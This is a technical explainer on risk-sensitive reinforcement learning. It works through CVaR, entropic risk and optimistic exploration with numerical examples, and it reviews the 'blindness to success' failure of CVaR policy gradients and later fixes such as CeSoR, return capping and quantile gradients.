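# Risk-Sensitive Objectives in Reinforcement-Learning Exploration: CVaR, Entropic Risk and Optimism

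## Return distributions, risk measures and optimism

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it observes a state, such as its position in a maze, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Because the environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, the same policy can produce many different returns. The standard objective is to maximize the average return.

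Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average return with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes or, less often, to good ones. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a patient facing a knee replacement. The patient will have the operation only once or twice in a lifetime, so the average over hundreds of operations may matter less than how badly a single one can go.

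Changing the objective affects both the final policy and exploration, in which the learner tries actions whose results it does not yet know well. The learner generates its own data, choosing each action partly from its current estimates. If those estimates weigh bad outcomes heavily, a few early accidents may keep it away from a part of the environment that it needed to see. By changing exploration, the objective also affects how much harm the learner suffers while it learns.

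### Learning a whole distribution

An ordinary learner stores one number for each state and action, Q(s,a), the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It improves these numbers with Bellman's equation, under which the value of an action is the average reward plus γ times the average value of whatever comes next:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a)] + γ E[Q(S′,A′)]

Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the return distribution instead, that is, the probabilities of all the returns that the policy can produce from that state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out of Bellman's equation and wrote

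Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Z(S′,A′)

where Z is the random return itself and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. To update an estimate, one takes the distribution at the next state, shrinks it by γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results over the possible next states. For a fixed policy they proved that this procedure, repeated, converges to the true return distribution.

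When the policy changes during learning, the guarantee is weaker: the average returns still converge, but their distributions may not. In one example, the learner chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions are optimal because both average 0, and under some tie-breaking rules the estimate alternates forever between the two distributions. This matters to a risk-averse learner, because one distribution is riskier than the other, but not to a learner that only maximizes the average. In 2019, Keramati and colleagues knew of no convergence result for distributional updates that choose actions by anything other than the average.

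A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so every method has to choose a format for approximating it. C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 possible returns in advance, called atoms, and has a neural network output a probability for each. In their Atari experiments the atoms ran from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. After an update, the shifted returns seldom land on an atom. For example, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the atom at 2 moves to 2.98, between the atoms at 2.8 and 3.2. C51 then divides its probability between these neighbours in proportion to nearness, 55% to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2. This preserves the mean but widens the distribution, so C51 overestimates the variance, as Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The error is harmless for a learner that acts on averages, but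 may not be for one that acts on the spread or the tail.

The alternative is to fix the probabilities and learn the returns. The τ-quantile of a distribution is the return that a fraction τ of outcomes do not exceed. A network can learn it from samples with an asymmetric penalty. For τ = 0.1, a sample below the current estimate is penalized 0.9 per unit of distance and a sample above it 0.1, so the estimate settles where a tenth of the samples lie below it. An earlier algorithm, QR-DQN, learned a fixed list of quantiles this way. The implicit quantile network of Dabney and colleagues takes any τ between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the corresponding quantile. Averaging its output over random values of τ gives the mean return. Averaging only over values from the bottom tenth gives the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes, without any change to the network. This convenience is a large part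 of why distributional methods appear so often in work on risk.

### Turning a distribution into one number

To rank its actions, a learner still has to reduce each return distribution to a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as a separate step, in which the choice of number encodes the attitude to risk. The possible numbers can differ widely even in a simple example with two actions. Action A returns 1 for certain, while action B returns 2 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Action B has the higher mean return, 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so a learner that maximises the mean chooses it.

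Value-at-risk, or VaR, at level α is the α-quantile of the return. At α = 0.2 the gamble's VaR is 2, because the −4 covers only the worst tenth of outcomes and the next tenth pays 2. By this measure the gamble beats the sure 1, and it would still do so if the −4 were −4,000. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) call it a very serious shortcoming that VaR gives the point where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes within it are.

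Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, half of the gamble's worst fifth consists of −4s and the other half of 2s, so the CVaR is (−4 + 2)/2 = −1, well below the sure 1. A common textbook definition, the average of all returns at or below the VaR, can give the wrong value when outcomes are discrete. The VaR here is 2, so that definition includes every return and gives the plain mean, 1.4. Counting only returns strictly below the VaR gives −4, which is also wrong. Rockafellar and Uryasev correct this by splitting the probability at the threshold and including only enough of it to bring the tail's total probability to α.

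The formula most used in learning algorithms is older. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR at the same time. For returns it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) E[(ν − R)⁺] }

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number ν is a trial threshold, and the second term charges for the amount by which returns fall short of it. In the gamble with α = 0.2, a threshold between −4 and 2 leaves only the −4 short, and the bracket is ν − 5 × 0.1 × (ν + 4), or 0.5ν − 2, which climbs to −1 at ν = 2. Beyond 2 both outcomes fall short and the bracket becomes 7 − 4ν, which falls. So the maximum is −1, and it sits at the VaR. The gain is practical. An awkward average over a tail of unknown position turns into an ordinary average over all samples, plus a search over one extra number.

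Throughout, α is the size of the tail. At α = 1 CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return. For costs, where high is bad, CVaR is the average over the highest fraction α. The meaning of α varies in the literature. Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses and let α be a confidence level such as 0.95, so their tail has size 1 − α. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses α for the tail size in one equation and for the confidence level two equations later.

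Entropic risk keeps every outcome but weighs them exponentially. For a return R it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

and the sign of β sets the attitude: negative β means aversion to risk, positive β means seeking it. Work on this criterion in sequential decisions goes back to Howard and Matheson in 1972. For the gamble at β = −1, the expectation is 0.9 × e⁻² + 0.1 × e⁴, about 0.12 + 5.46, and minus the logarithm of that sum is about −1.72. Nearly all of the sum comes from the one bad outcome, although it has a probability of only a tenth. Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, give the approximation for β near zero, which is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. It explains the sign convention well enough. At β = −1 it is already useless here, since the gamble's variance is 3.24 and the approximation gives −0.22.

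Mean-variance objectives subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of the quantiles in which a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is the spectral risk measure that puts equal weight on the worst fraction α of outcomes and no weight on the rest.

| Measure | Sure 1 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.4 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
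| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = −1 | 1 | −1.72 |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 1 | 1.89 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | −0.22 |

Calling a learner "risk-averse" therefore means little unless the level of risk aversion is given. A CVaR learner takes the gamble when α is above 0.6, and an entropic learner takes it when β is above about −0.185, even though a β between that value and zero is still risk-averse.

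Entropic risk and CVaR also differ in how they can be optimized over many steps. With entropic risk, a learner can work backwards from the end of the episode and choose the best action at each state, much as it can with the mean. Liang and Luo trace this to an independence property: if one distribution is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. CVaR lacks this property, and its best policy may depend on the rewards already received as well as on the current state.

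### Randomness and ignorance

Calculating any of these numbers requires the return distribution, which the learner does not know early in training. An action can then look uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that remains no matter how much data the learner collects. Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's ignorance, which shrinks with data. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning (2022)* connects aleatoric uncertainty with inherently risky states and actions, and epistemic uncertainty with the limited information the learner has gathered so far. In the gamble, the one-in-ten chance of a −4 is aleatoric, while not knowing whether that chance is one in ten or one in a hundred is epistemic.

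In principle, the return distribution Z contains only aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it describes the randomness of the interaction, not uncertainty about the environment. But a learner has only an estimate of Z, and *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) points out that the spread of this estimate mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a network has seen few samples of an action, errors in its learned quantiles scatter them, and this scatter looks the same as risk.

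Their remedy compares several networks that fit the data about equally well. Disagreement between the networks about a quantile is a sign of ignorance, so the variance of that quantile across the networks, averaged over all quantiles, measures the epistemic part. To measure the aleatoric part, they average each quantile across the networks, which cancels much of the error, and then take the variance of these averaged quantiles. The two parts add up to the total variance, which is all epistemic without data and all aleatoric with unlimited data. Two networks are enough for an unbiased estimate of both parts. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained by Bellman updates learns from another estimate rather than from complete returns, so the disagreement measures ignorance only about that one-step target. They still find this measure useful for spotting actions that the learner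 has seldom tried.

### Optimism and its collision with aversion

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable estimate consistent with the data, which gives it a reason to try actions it knows little about. It usually does this by adding an exploration bonus to the estimate. The bonus shrinks as the learner visits the state and action more often, and is typically c/√n after n visits, where c is a constant. The square root reflects the rate at which the error of an average falls as samples accumulate. In environments too large for counting, the learner can instead use a pseudo-count, derived from a statistical model's measure of how familiar a state is, or the disagreement among several networks. When the estimate is of a cost, optimism means lowering it.

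The argument for optimism is that a learner can correct an overestimate by acting on it. If it overestimates an action's value, it chooses the action, observes lower returns than expected and revises the estimate, whereas an underestimate leads it to avoid the action and so collect no new data that could correct the error.

Risk aversion pushes a learner towards errors that do not correct themselves. Suppose a learner has tried the gamble five times and estimates its CVaR at α = 0.2 from those results. The worst fifth of five results is the single worst one, so the estimate is 2 if no −4 has turned up, which happens 59% of the time, and −4 otherwise. The true value is −1. A learner whose estimate is 2 keeps gambling and will soon find out more, but one whose estimate is −4 switches to the sure 1 and stays there, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate.

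For this gamble, the second learner is right by luck. Suppose instead that the −4 has a probability of one in a hundred. The CVaR at 0.2 is then 1.7, better than the sure thing, but about one learner in twenty will get a −4 within five tries, arrive at the same estimate of −4, and permanently abandon the better action. Four 2s and a −4 are consistent with either gamble. Risk aversion lowers the action's value because of its bad tail, while optimism raises it because the learner has little experience with the action, and five samples are too few to determine which adjustment is appropriate.

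McCarthy and colleagues state as a general fact that risk aversion makes exploration conservative and often leads learners to inferior policies. The mechanism is plausible, but the generalisation goes further than the evidence, and some early experiments with implicit quantile networks conflict with it. Dabney and colleagues trained risk-averse, neutral and risk-seeking versions of their learner on six Atari games and scored all of them by average return. They expected the risk-seeking objective to strengthen exploration, but that version did significantly worse than the neutral one on three games. Both averse versions had a clear advantage on two, *Asterix* and *Assault*, though the more averse one, CVaR at level 0.1, did somewhat worse on two others. Dabney and colleagues leave the reason open and suggest that aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which in many games is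 also the way to score. Atari games are a special case in that respect, but the result does mean that one cannot predict how well a learner will explore just from whether it avoids or seeks risk.

A learner can try to use aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for different purposes. The algorithm of Clements and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the estimated aleatoric spread from each action's mean. It then draws a random value around the result, with a width that depends on the epistemic uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest draw. Choosing by a random draw from the learner's beliefs is called Thompson sampling, and it is an alternative to adding a fixed bonus. The penalty makes risky actions less likely to be chosen, while the random draw gives unfamiliar ones an occasional chance. How well this works depends on how well the learner can separate the two kinds of uncertainty,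 which it has to do when data are scarcest.

### A careful policy and a careful education

A trained policy has low risk if its returns have a good CVaR or entropic value. Training losses are the bad outcomes, or breaches of a safety limit, that occur while the algorithm is still learning that policy. An algorithm can limit either of these without limiting the other. Keramati and colleagues aim to find a policy with a good CVaR from as little experience as possible, and they explicitly treat safe exploration, which means avoiding very poor outcomes during learning, as a different problem. They recommend their method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

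After one −4 in five tries, the learner values the gamble at −4. If it knows the sure 1 well enough to need no bonus there, a bonus of c/√n on the gamble must exceed 5 to bring the learner back, so c must be just over 11.2. If the estimate then settles at its true value of −1, the same bonus keeps the learner choosing the gamble until it has played about 31 times, with roughly three of those plays paying −4. The learner then takes the sure 1, as it would have without the bonus.

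Most theoretical work on exploration uses regret, which does not measure these losses directly. Regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, of the policies used relative to the best policy under the chosen objective. Under CVaR at 0.2, the gamble is worth −1 and the best policy is worth 1, so each play adds 2 to the regret, whether it pays 2 or −4. After 31 plays, the regret is 62 regardless of how many paid −4.

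Clements and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two kinds of risk. A learner crosses a grid of two rows and five columns to reach a goal worth 10 points, losing 1 point per step. The short path runs along the edge of a cliff, where each windy tile has a 5% chance of a gust knocking the learner off, and its average return is 4.8. The safe path always returns 4. Clements and colleagues trained two risk-averse learners that differed only in how they measured risk. One used the raw spread of its learned quantiles, and the other used the corrected aleatoric estimate. Both ended up on the safe path, but over 30 training runs the learner using the raw spread overestimated the randomness, took longer to identify the safe path, and fell off the cliff more often before it did.

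## A CVaR learner that misses the safe route through a maze

In the cliff experiment of Clements and colleagues, both risk-averse learners eventually settled on the safe path. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that takes the safe route in up to half of its training episodes but still ends up with a policy that never uses it. The learner explores enough to find the route but fails because its update rule ignores the episodes in which it succeeded.

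### The guarded maze

The maze is an 8-by-8-unit square with walls inside it. The learner starts at a random point in the lower left quarter, observes its position, and at each step moves one unit left, right, up or down, with some random noise. It loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. An episode ends at the target or after 160 steps, so a learner that never reaches the target scores −32.

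The shortest route crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and penalises any learner that passes. The penalty follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points, so small penalties are common and very large ones are rare. Averaged over all crossings, the penalty is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than the learner would lose through the extra steps of the long route. A learner that maximises the mean return should therefore take the short route.

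Payments are far higher in the worst 5% of crossings. The payment exceeds c with probability 0.2 × e^(−c/32), which equals 5% when c is 32 × ln 4, or about 44. For an exponential distribution, the average excess over any threshold equals the distribution's mean, here 32, so the average payment in the worst 5% of crossings is 44 + 32, or about 76.

Under CVaR at α = 0.05, a policy that takes the short route scored −63 in tests, and one that takes the long route scored −7. The standard CVaR learner ends up with a policy that avoids the guard but never reaches the target. This policy scores −32 every time, which is better than the short route but much worse than the long one.

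Uncertainty about whether a guard will be present is usually called aleatoric, but Greenberg and colleagues call it epistemic because it comes from the environment's conditions. They use "aleatoric" for variation that comes from the learner's own actions.

### How the update loses the long route

A policy-gradient method describes the policy by a set of adjustable parameters. It runs a batch of N episodes and then shifts the parameters so that some actions become more likely and others less. The standard version for CVaR, which Greenberg and colleagues take from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), estimates the direction of the shift as

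(1/αN) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] (Rᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch. 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] is 1 if the episode's return is at or below q and 0 otherwise, so only the worst αN episodes count. The last sum is the direction that would make the actions of episode i more likely. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive for these episodes, the update makes their actions less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below q, and good actions become more likely only as a result.

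In the maze, N is 400 and α is 0.05, so each update uses the 20 worst episodes. At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reach the target by the short route and about 10% by the long one. By a rough estimate, 56 of the roughly 280 short-route episodes meet a guard. If the short route takes about six steps, a payment above 42 brings the return below −32, and about 15 of the 56 payments are that large. The worst 20 are those 15 episodes and five that ran out of time. The five return −32, which is also the quantile q, so they contribute nothing to the update, and the 15 push the policy away from the short route.

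This works for a while. The learner crosses the guarded zone less often, and by about the fifteenth batch half of the episodes take the long route. But fewer crossings also mean fewer very large penalties, and after about ten updates the 20 worst episodes in most batches all return exactly −32. Every episode's return is then either above q, which makes the indicator 0, or equal to q, which makes Rᵢ − q equal to 0, so the whole gradient is zero.

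No long-route episode entered the worst 20 during training. By the thirtieth batch, 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target. According to Greenberg and colleagues, most of the change after the gradient vanished came from momentum in the optimiser, which keeps moving the parameters in the direction of earlier updates. They call the phenomenon "blindness to success".

They also prove how hard it is to escape. A policy has a β-tail barrier if all quantiles of its return from 0 up to β are equal, so that at least a fraction β of outcomes tie for worst. (This β is a quantile level and has nothing to do with the β of entropic risk.) Their Theorem 1 says that if β is larger than α, the probability that the batch quantile rises above the barrier even once in the next n updates is at most

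n × e^(−2N(β−α)²)

The proof considers one update at a time. For q to rise above the barrier, at least a fraction 1 − α of the episodes in the batch must score better than the barrier, but each does so with probability at most 1 − β. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent samples is from its expected value, limits the chance of this to e^(−2N(β−α)²). If fewer episodes score better than the barrier, the gradient is zero and the policy does not change, so the next batch has the same odds. Adding up the chances over n updates gives the bound.

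With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, about 100 episodes in each batch tie for worst, and an escape requires a batch with no more than about 20 of them. The chance of escape per update is at most e^(−2 × 400 × 0.2²) = e^(−32), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million updates, it is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The barrier in the maze was far wider, at β = 0.9, and training lasted only 250 updates, so the bound there is below 10⁻²⁴⁰. A larger batch makes escape even less likely, because N is in the exponent.

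The theorem depends on exact ties. If the tail is only nearly flat, the gradient is small but not zero, and the bound does not apply. Earlier analysis of the CVaR gradient assumed continuous returns, which rules out ties. But ties are common in practice, since any task with a fixed penalty for running out of time can produce them.

### Starting neutral and sampling danger

Greenberg and colleagues address this with CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), an algorithm that changes which episodes enter the update and the conditions under which the learner collects them.

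The soft-risk part replaces α in the update with a level α′ that starts at 1 and falls linearly to α over the first 80% of training. In the maze, α′ is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200 of 250. When α′ is 1, the threshold q is the best return in the batch and every episode contributes to the update. An episode that ran out of time has a return far below q, while a long-route episode has a return close to it, so the update penalises the timed-out episode much more and the long route can gain probability.

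The schedule is not enough by itself. Greenberg and colleagues trained a version with only the schedule, and it learned the short route. While α′ is large, the objective is close to the mean, and the short route is better on average. By the time α′ is small enough for the objective to penalise the guard, the long route no longer appears in the learner's episodes. Starting from an already trained risk-neutral policy fails for the same reason.

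The cross-entropy part makes the guard more dangerous during training. A sampler controls two numbers, the probability that a guard is present and the average payment. After each batch, it selects the episodes with the worst returns and resets both to their averages over those episodes, so the next batch has more guards and higher payments. A fifth of each batch still uses the true conditions, which lets CeSoR estimate the true quantile and detect changes in the source of danger. Without the schedule, this part also fails, because the long-route episodes still do not count toward the policy update.

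To correct for sampling from an altered maze, CeSoR weights each episode by how probable its conditions are in the real maze relative to the altered one. With exact weights, oversampling dangerous conditions would reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average. If the sampler could draw only from the worst fraction α of episodes, the gradient's variance would fall to at most α times its former value. Greenberg and colleagues say the sampler and the schedule work well together because the sampler preserves the risk aversion that the schedule takes away. The weights should cancel that effect on average, so the extra risk aversion presumably comes from the steadier gradient or from clipping the weights to between 1/5 and 5. This practical shortcut can give the most dangerous episodes too much weight.

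CeSoR learned the long route. The test returns below include the distributional learners that Greenberg and colleagues tried in their Appendix H.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and acting | −32 | −32 |
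| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR gives up 2 points of mean return compared with the risk-neutral policy gradient and improves the CVaR by 56.

The second domain is a driving game in which the learner's car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without colliding. The leader makes 20 random choices per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. At α = 0.01, CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its policy kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral policy had. The standard CVaR policy gradient did worse than the risk-neutral learner even on CVaR.

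In the third domain the learner rents servers to handle user requests, with a sudden peak in demand about once every 72 one-hour episodes. The standard CVaR learner did find a workable policy here, but an expensive one that runs eight servers at all times. CeSoR's policy usually runs five and adds more when a peak arrives. Compared with the risk-neutral learner, its CVaR cost was 44% lower and its average cost 7% higher. Compared with the standard CVaR learner, its CVaR cost was 17% lower and its average cost 33% lower. The confidence bands on the training curves in all three domains come from resampling episodes rather than repeating the training, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

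CeSoR's main limitation is that someone must be able to control the environment's conditions and choose a suitable family of distributions for them. That is easy in a simulator. Greenberg and colleagues also suggest a physical case, in which the developers of a self-driving car collect more data at dangerous hours. In the maze, CeSoR begins with an objective that favours the short route, and it makes the guard appear more often and impose a larger penalty than it really would. The learner's training losses are therefore higher than they would be under ordinary conditions, even if its final policy is low-risk. This matters more on a road than in a simulated maze, because other people would bear the losses.

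### Does the same thing happen to distributional learners?

QR-DQN learns quantiles, so it could in principle represent both routes and compare their tails. Greenberg and colleagues tried two risk-averse versions. One learned the return distribution of a risk-neutral policy and applied CVaR only when choosing actions after training. Its estimates were wrong because they were computed for a policy whose later actions maximise the mean. The other also used CVaR in training and scored exactly the same as the CVaR policy gradient.

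Greenberg and colleagues conclude that blindness to success is a general limitation of risk-averse reinforcement learning. The identical score suggests the same cause but does not establish it. In their account, QR-DQN's loss for the low quantiles gives very little weight to high returns. This has a similar effect to throwing away whole episodes, which QR-DQN does not do.

Another possible explanation is that choosing the action with the highest CVaR at each step may not lead to the policy with the best CVaR for the whole episode. Lim and Malik (2022) gave counterexamples that show this, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*. Results from one maze and one implementation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

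### Putting the discarded episodes back to use

Later methods try to recover the lost information without controlling the environment. Most of them use a modified maze, and McCarthy and colleagues also made a version with costs for their algorithm, ORAC. In Luo and colleagues' version, each step has a reward of −1, the goal gives 10, and a red square whose reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 30 replaces the guard. Episodes stop after 100 steps, so running out of time scores −100 before discounting. At α = 0.1, the short route has a CVaR of roughly −50. Running out of time is therefore the worst option, whereas in the original maze it was better than the short route under CVaR. The standard CVaR learner still fails, because a random policy runs out of time so often that the tail of its returns is flat from the start.

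At each state, Luo and colleagues' learner follows an adjustable policy with probability w and a risk-neutral policy with probability 1 − w. The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy and w, while the risk-neutral policy can learn from every stored episode. The risk-neutral policy also reaches the goal often enough that the worst returns are no longer all equal. In the maze, w ended up high only near the start, where the two routes separate.

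That success is partly due to the set-up, because Luo and colleagues gave the learner the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance. In their other tasks, the learner had to learn that policy during training. In two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, the standard CVaR learner stayed near its starting point, while the mixture moved away from the region with noisy rewards. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits tasks in which caution matters in only a few states. If the cautious policy differs from the risk-neutral one almost everywhere, the risk-neutral part helps little.

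Return capping uses every episode in the update but limits how much high returns contribute. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, replace each return R with min(R, C), where C is the cap, and maximise the average. They prove that the resulting policy also maximises CVaR if C equals the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns. For any policy, the worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the capped average, and the remaining episodes contribute at most (1 − α) × C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so no policy can have a higher capped average.

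In the original maze, a cap of −7 would turn a long-route return of 2 into −7 and leave a timed-out return at −32. The long route's 25-point lead would give the learner a clear signal. But nobody knows the right cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it from the α-quantile of the current policy, which is −32 for a learner stuck behind the tail barrier. A cap of −32 would make every return of −32 or more count the same, and the gradient would vanish again. They therefore set a minimum for the cap, slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. This minimum must not exceed the α-quantile of the optimal policy, a condition they assume but do not prove.

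Mead and colleagues also object to CeSoR's schedule, because a learner that starts out risk-neutral may get stuck at the risk-neutral optimum when it is far from the CVaR optimum. The version of CeSoR with only the schedule got stuck this way in the maze.

In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem and arrive at almost the same rewards. The best action under CVaR can depend on the rewards so far, so Bäuerle and Ott (2011) added a running budget to the state. The budget starts at minus the chosen threshold, and each reward is added to it. If the budget is negative when the episode ends, the learner receives a penalty equal to the shortfall. Its reward is otherwise zero, so it gets no feedback until the end.

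Muni and colleagues instead adjust the reward at every step by the change in the shortfall, subtracting when it grows and adding when it shrinks. With a threshold of −7 in the original maze, the budget starts at 7. The first seven steps carry no penalty, each further step loses 1 point until the deductions stop, and reaching the target restores the shortfall built up so far. A learner that never reaches the target loses 25 points in total. Without discounting, these are exactly the rewards that return capping produces with a cap of −7.

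To handle the unknown threshold, Mead and colleagues estimate one cap during training, while Muni and colleagues learn values for a grid of budgets and pick the best threshold afterwards. With their new rewards, the update converges to the correct values from any bounded starting point. Under the older rewards, an update restricted to bounded values has only one stable solution, which assigns zero to every state and so gives no basis for choosing between actions. However, the method of Muni and colleagues has to learn a larger table, and the grid introduces an approximation error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

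Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, keep the returns unchanged and add a second gradient. Since CVaR averages the quantiles below α, a learner can improve it by improving those quantiles. Unlike CVaR, a quantile of the total return can be optimised step by step with a version of Bellman's equation. Their critic learns the quantiles from every step of every episode, including successful ones, and provides a gradient even when the ordinary CVaR gradient is zero.

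Luo and Delage compared several of these methods in the modified maze, with 20 episodes per update and ten training runs each. At α = 0.1, the standard CVaR gradient used only two episodes per update and failed. Kim and Min's (2024) method, which weights each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail, made some progress at first but also failed. Return capping reached high returns but did not settle on the long route in every run, even though it was given the correct cap. Luo and Delage's method quickly settled on the long route.

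They ran the competing methods in their own implementation and warn that the results may differ from those of Mead and colleagues, who used a different training procedure. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment, so the comparison does not show whether any of the newer methods beats CeSoR. It is also unknown whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy.

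*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) studies problems in which the only decision is when to stop and collect a reward, such as when to exercise a financial option. Like CeSoR, its method starts with a tail level of 1 and lowers it gradually. In 24 option problems, it had the highest average CVaR and the shortest training time of the CVaR methods tested. Stopping does not affect how the price moves, so one recorded price path contains the reward for every possible stopping time. The update can use all of these rewards, even when the stopping time the learner chose gave a return above the quantile. A learner in the maze cannot do this, because an episode on the short route does not show what return the long route would have given.

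## Optimism added to a CVaR estimate

A learner in the maze can find out what return the long route gives only by taking it, and the methods described so far give it no particular reason to try a route it knows little about. CVaR-MDP, the algorithm that Keramati and colleagues published in 2020, encourages this exploration by shifting the estimated return distribution of every little-tried action toward higher returns, then picking the action whose shifted distribution has the highest CVaR.

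### Moving probability from the worst returns to the best

CVaR-MDP works on the cumulative distribution function F, which gives for each number x the probability of a return of x or less. After n tries of an action in a given state, it replaces F by

F̃(x) = max{ F(x) − c/√n, 0 } for every x below the highest possible return

and keeps F̃ = 1 at the highest possible return itself. The constant c sets the amount of optimism. Lowering F takes a total probability of c/√n away from the worst returns and gives it to the best one. To get the CVaR of the new distribution, one can simply ignore the worst fraction c/√n of outcomes and average the next fraction α.

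In this example, the gamble returns 2 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1, with α = 0.2, c = 0.5 and a highest return of 2. We assume that −4 has turned up in exactly a tenth of the tries. After 25 tries, the shift is 0.5/5 = 0.1, which removes all of the −4's probability, so the optimistic CVaR is 2. After 100 tries, the shift is 0.05 and half of that probability remains, so the optimistic CVaR is (0.05 × (−4) + 0.15 × 2)/0.2 = 0.5. For n ≥ 25 tries, the optimistic CVaR is −1 + 15/√n, which falls below the sure return of 1 at about the 57th try. The learner then gives up the gamble, after receiving −4 roughly six times.

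| Tries of the gamble | Shift c/√n | Probability left on −4 | Optimistic CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0 | 2 |
| 57 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.075 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.095 | −0.85 |

The shift doesn't raise the CVaR estimate for the option that always pays 1. After a single try, the shift moves half of that option's probability to 2, but the worst fifth of its outcomes are still all 1s.

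Observed frequencies rarely match the true ones this closely, and the purpose of adding optimism is to guard against unlucky early results. One −4 in five tries makes a learner without optimism abandon the gamble. With c = 0.5, the shift after five tries is 0.22, which is more than the observed frequency of 0.2, so the optimistic CVaR is 2 and the learner keeps trying the gamble. This prevents it from giving up the better action when the true probability of −4 is one in a hundred.

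Optimism does not correct the estimate if the −4 comes very early. If the first try yields −4, the observed frequency of −4 is 1 and the shift is only 0.5, so the estimate stays at −4. By the same calculation, a −4 on any of the first three tries makes the learner abandon the gamble permanently, since n stops growing once the learner stops trying. This happens to 27% of learners facing the original gamble and 3% of those facing the milder one. With c = 1, a single −4 never makes the learner stop, but the learner then needs about 225 tries to give up the original gamble, and about 22 of them yield −4.

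### Why lower the whole distribution

The shift comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. If one draws n independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed cumulative distribution differs from the true one by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

at any point. Lowering the observed function by this amount therefore puts it below the true function everywhere. Every quantile of the lowered distribution is then at least as high as the true quantile, and so is every average of quantiles, including CVaR at any level. This is why c does not have to change with α or with the range of returns.

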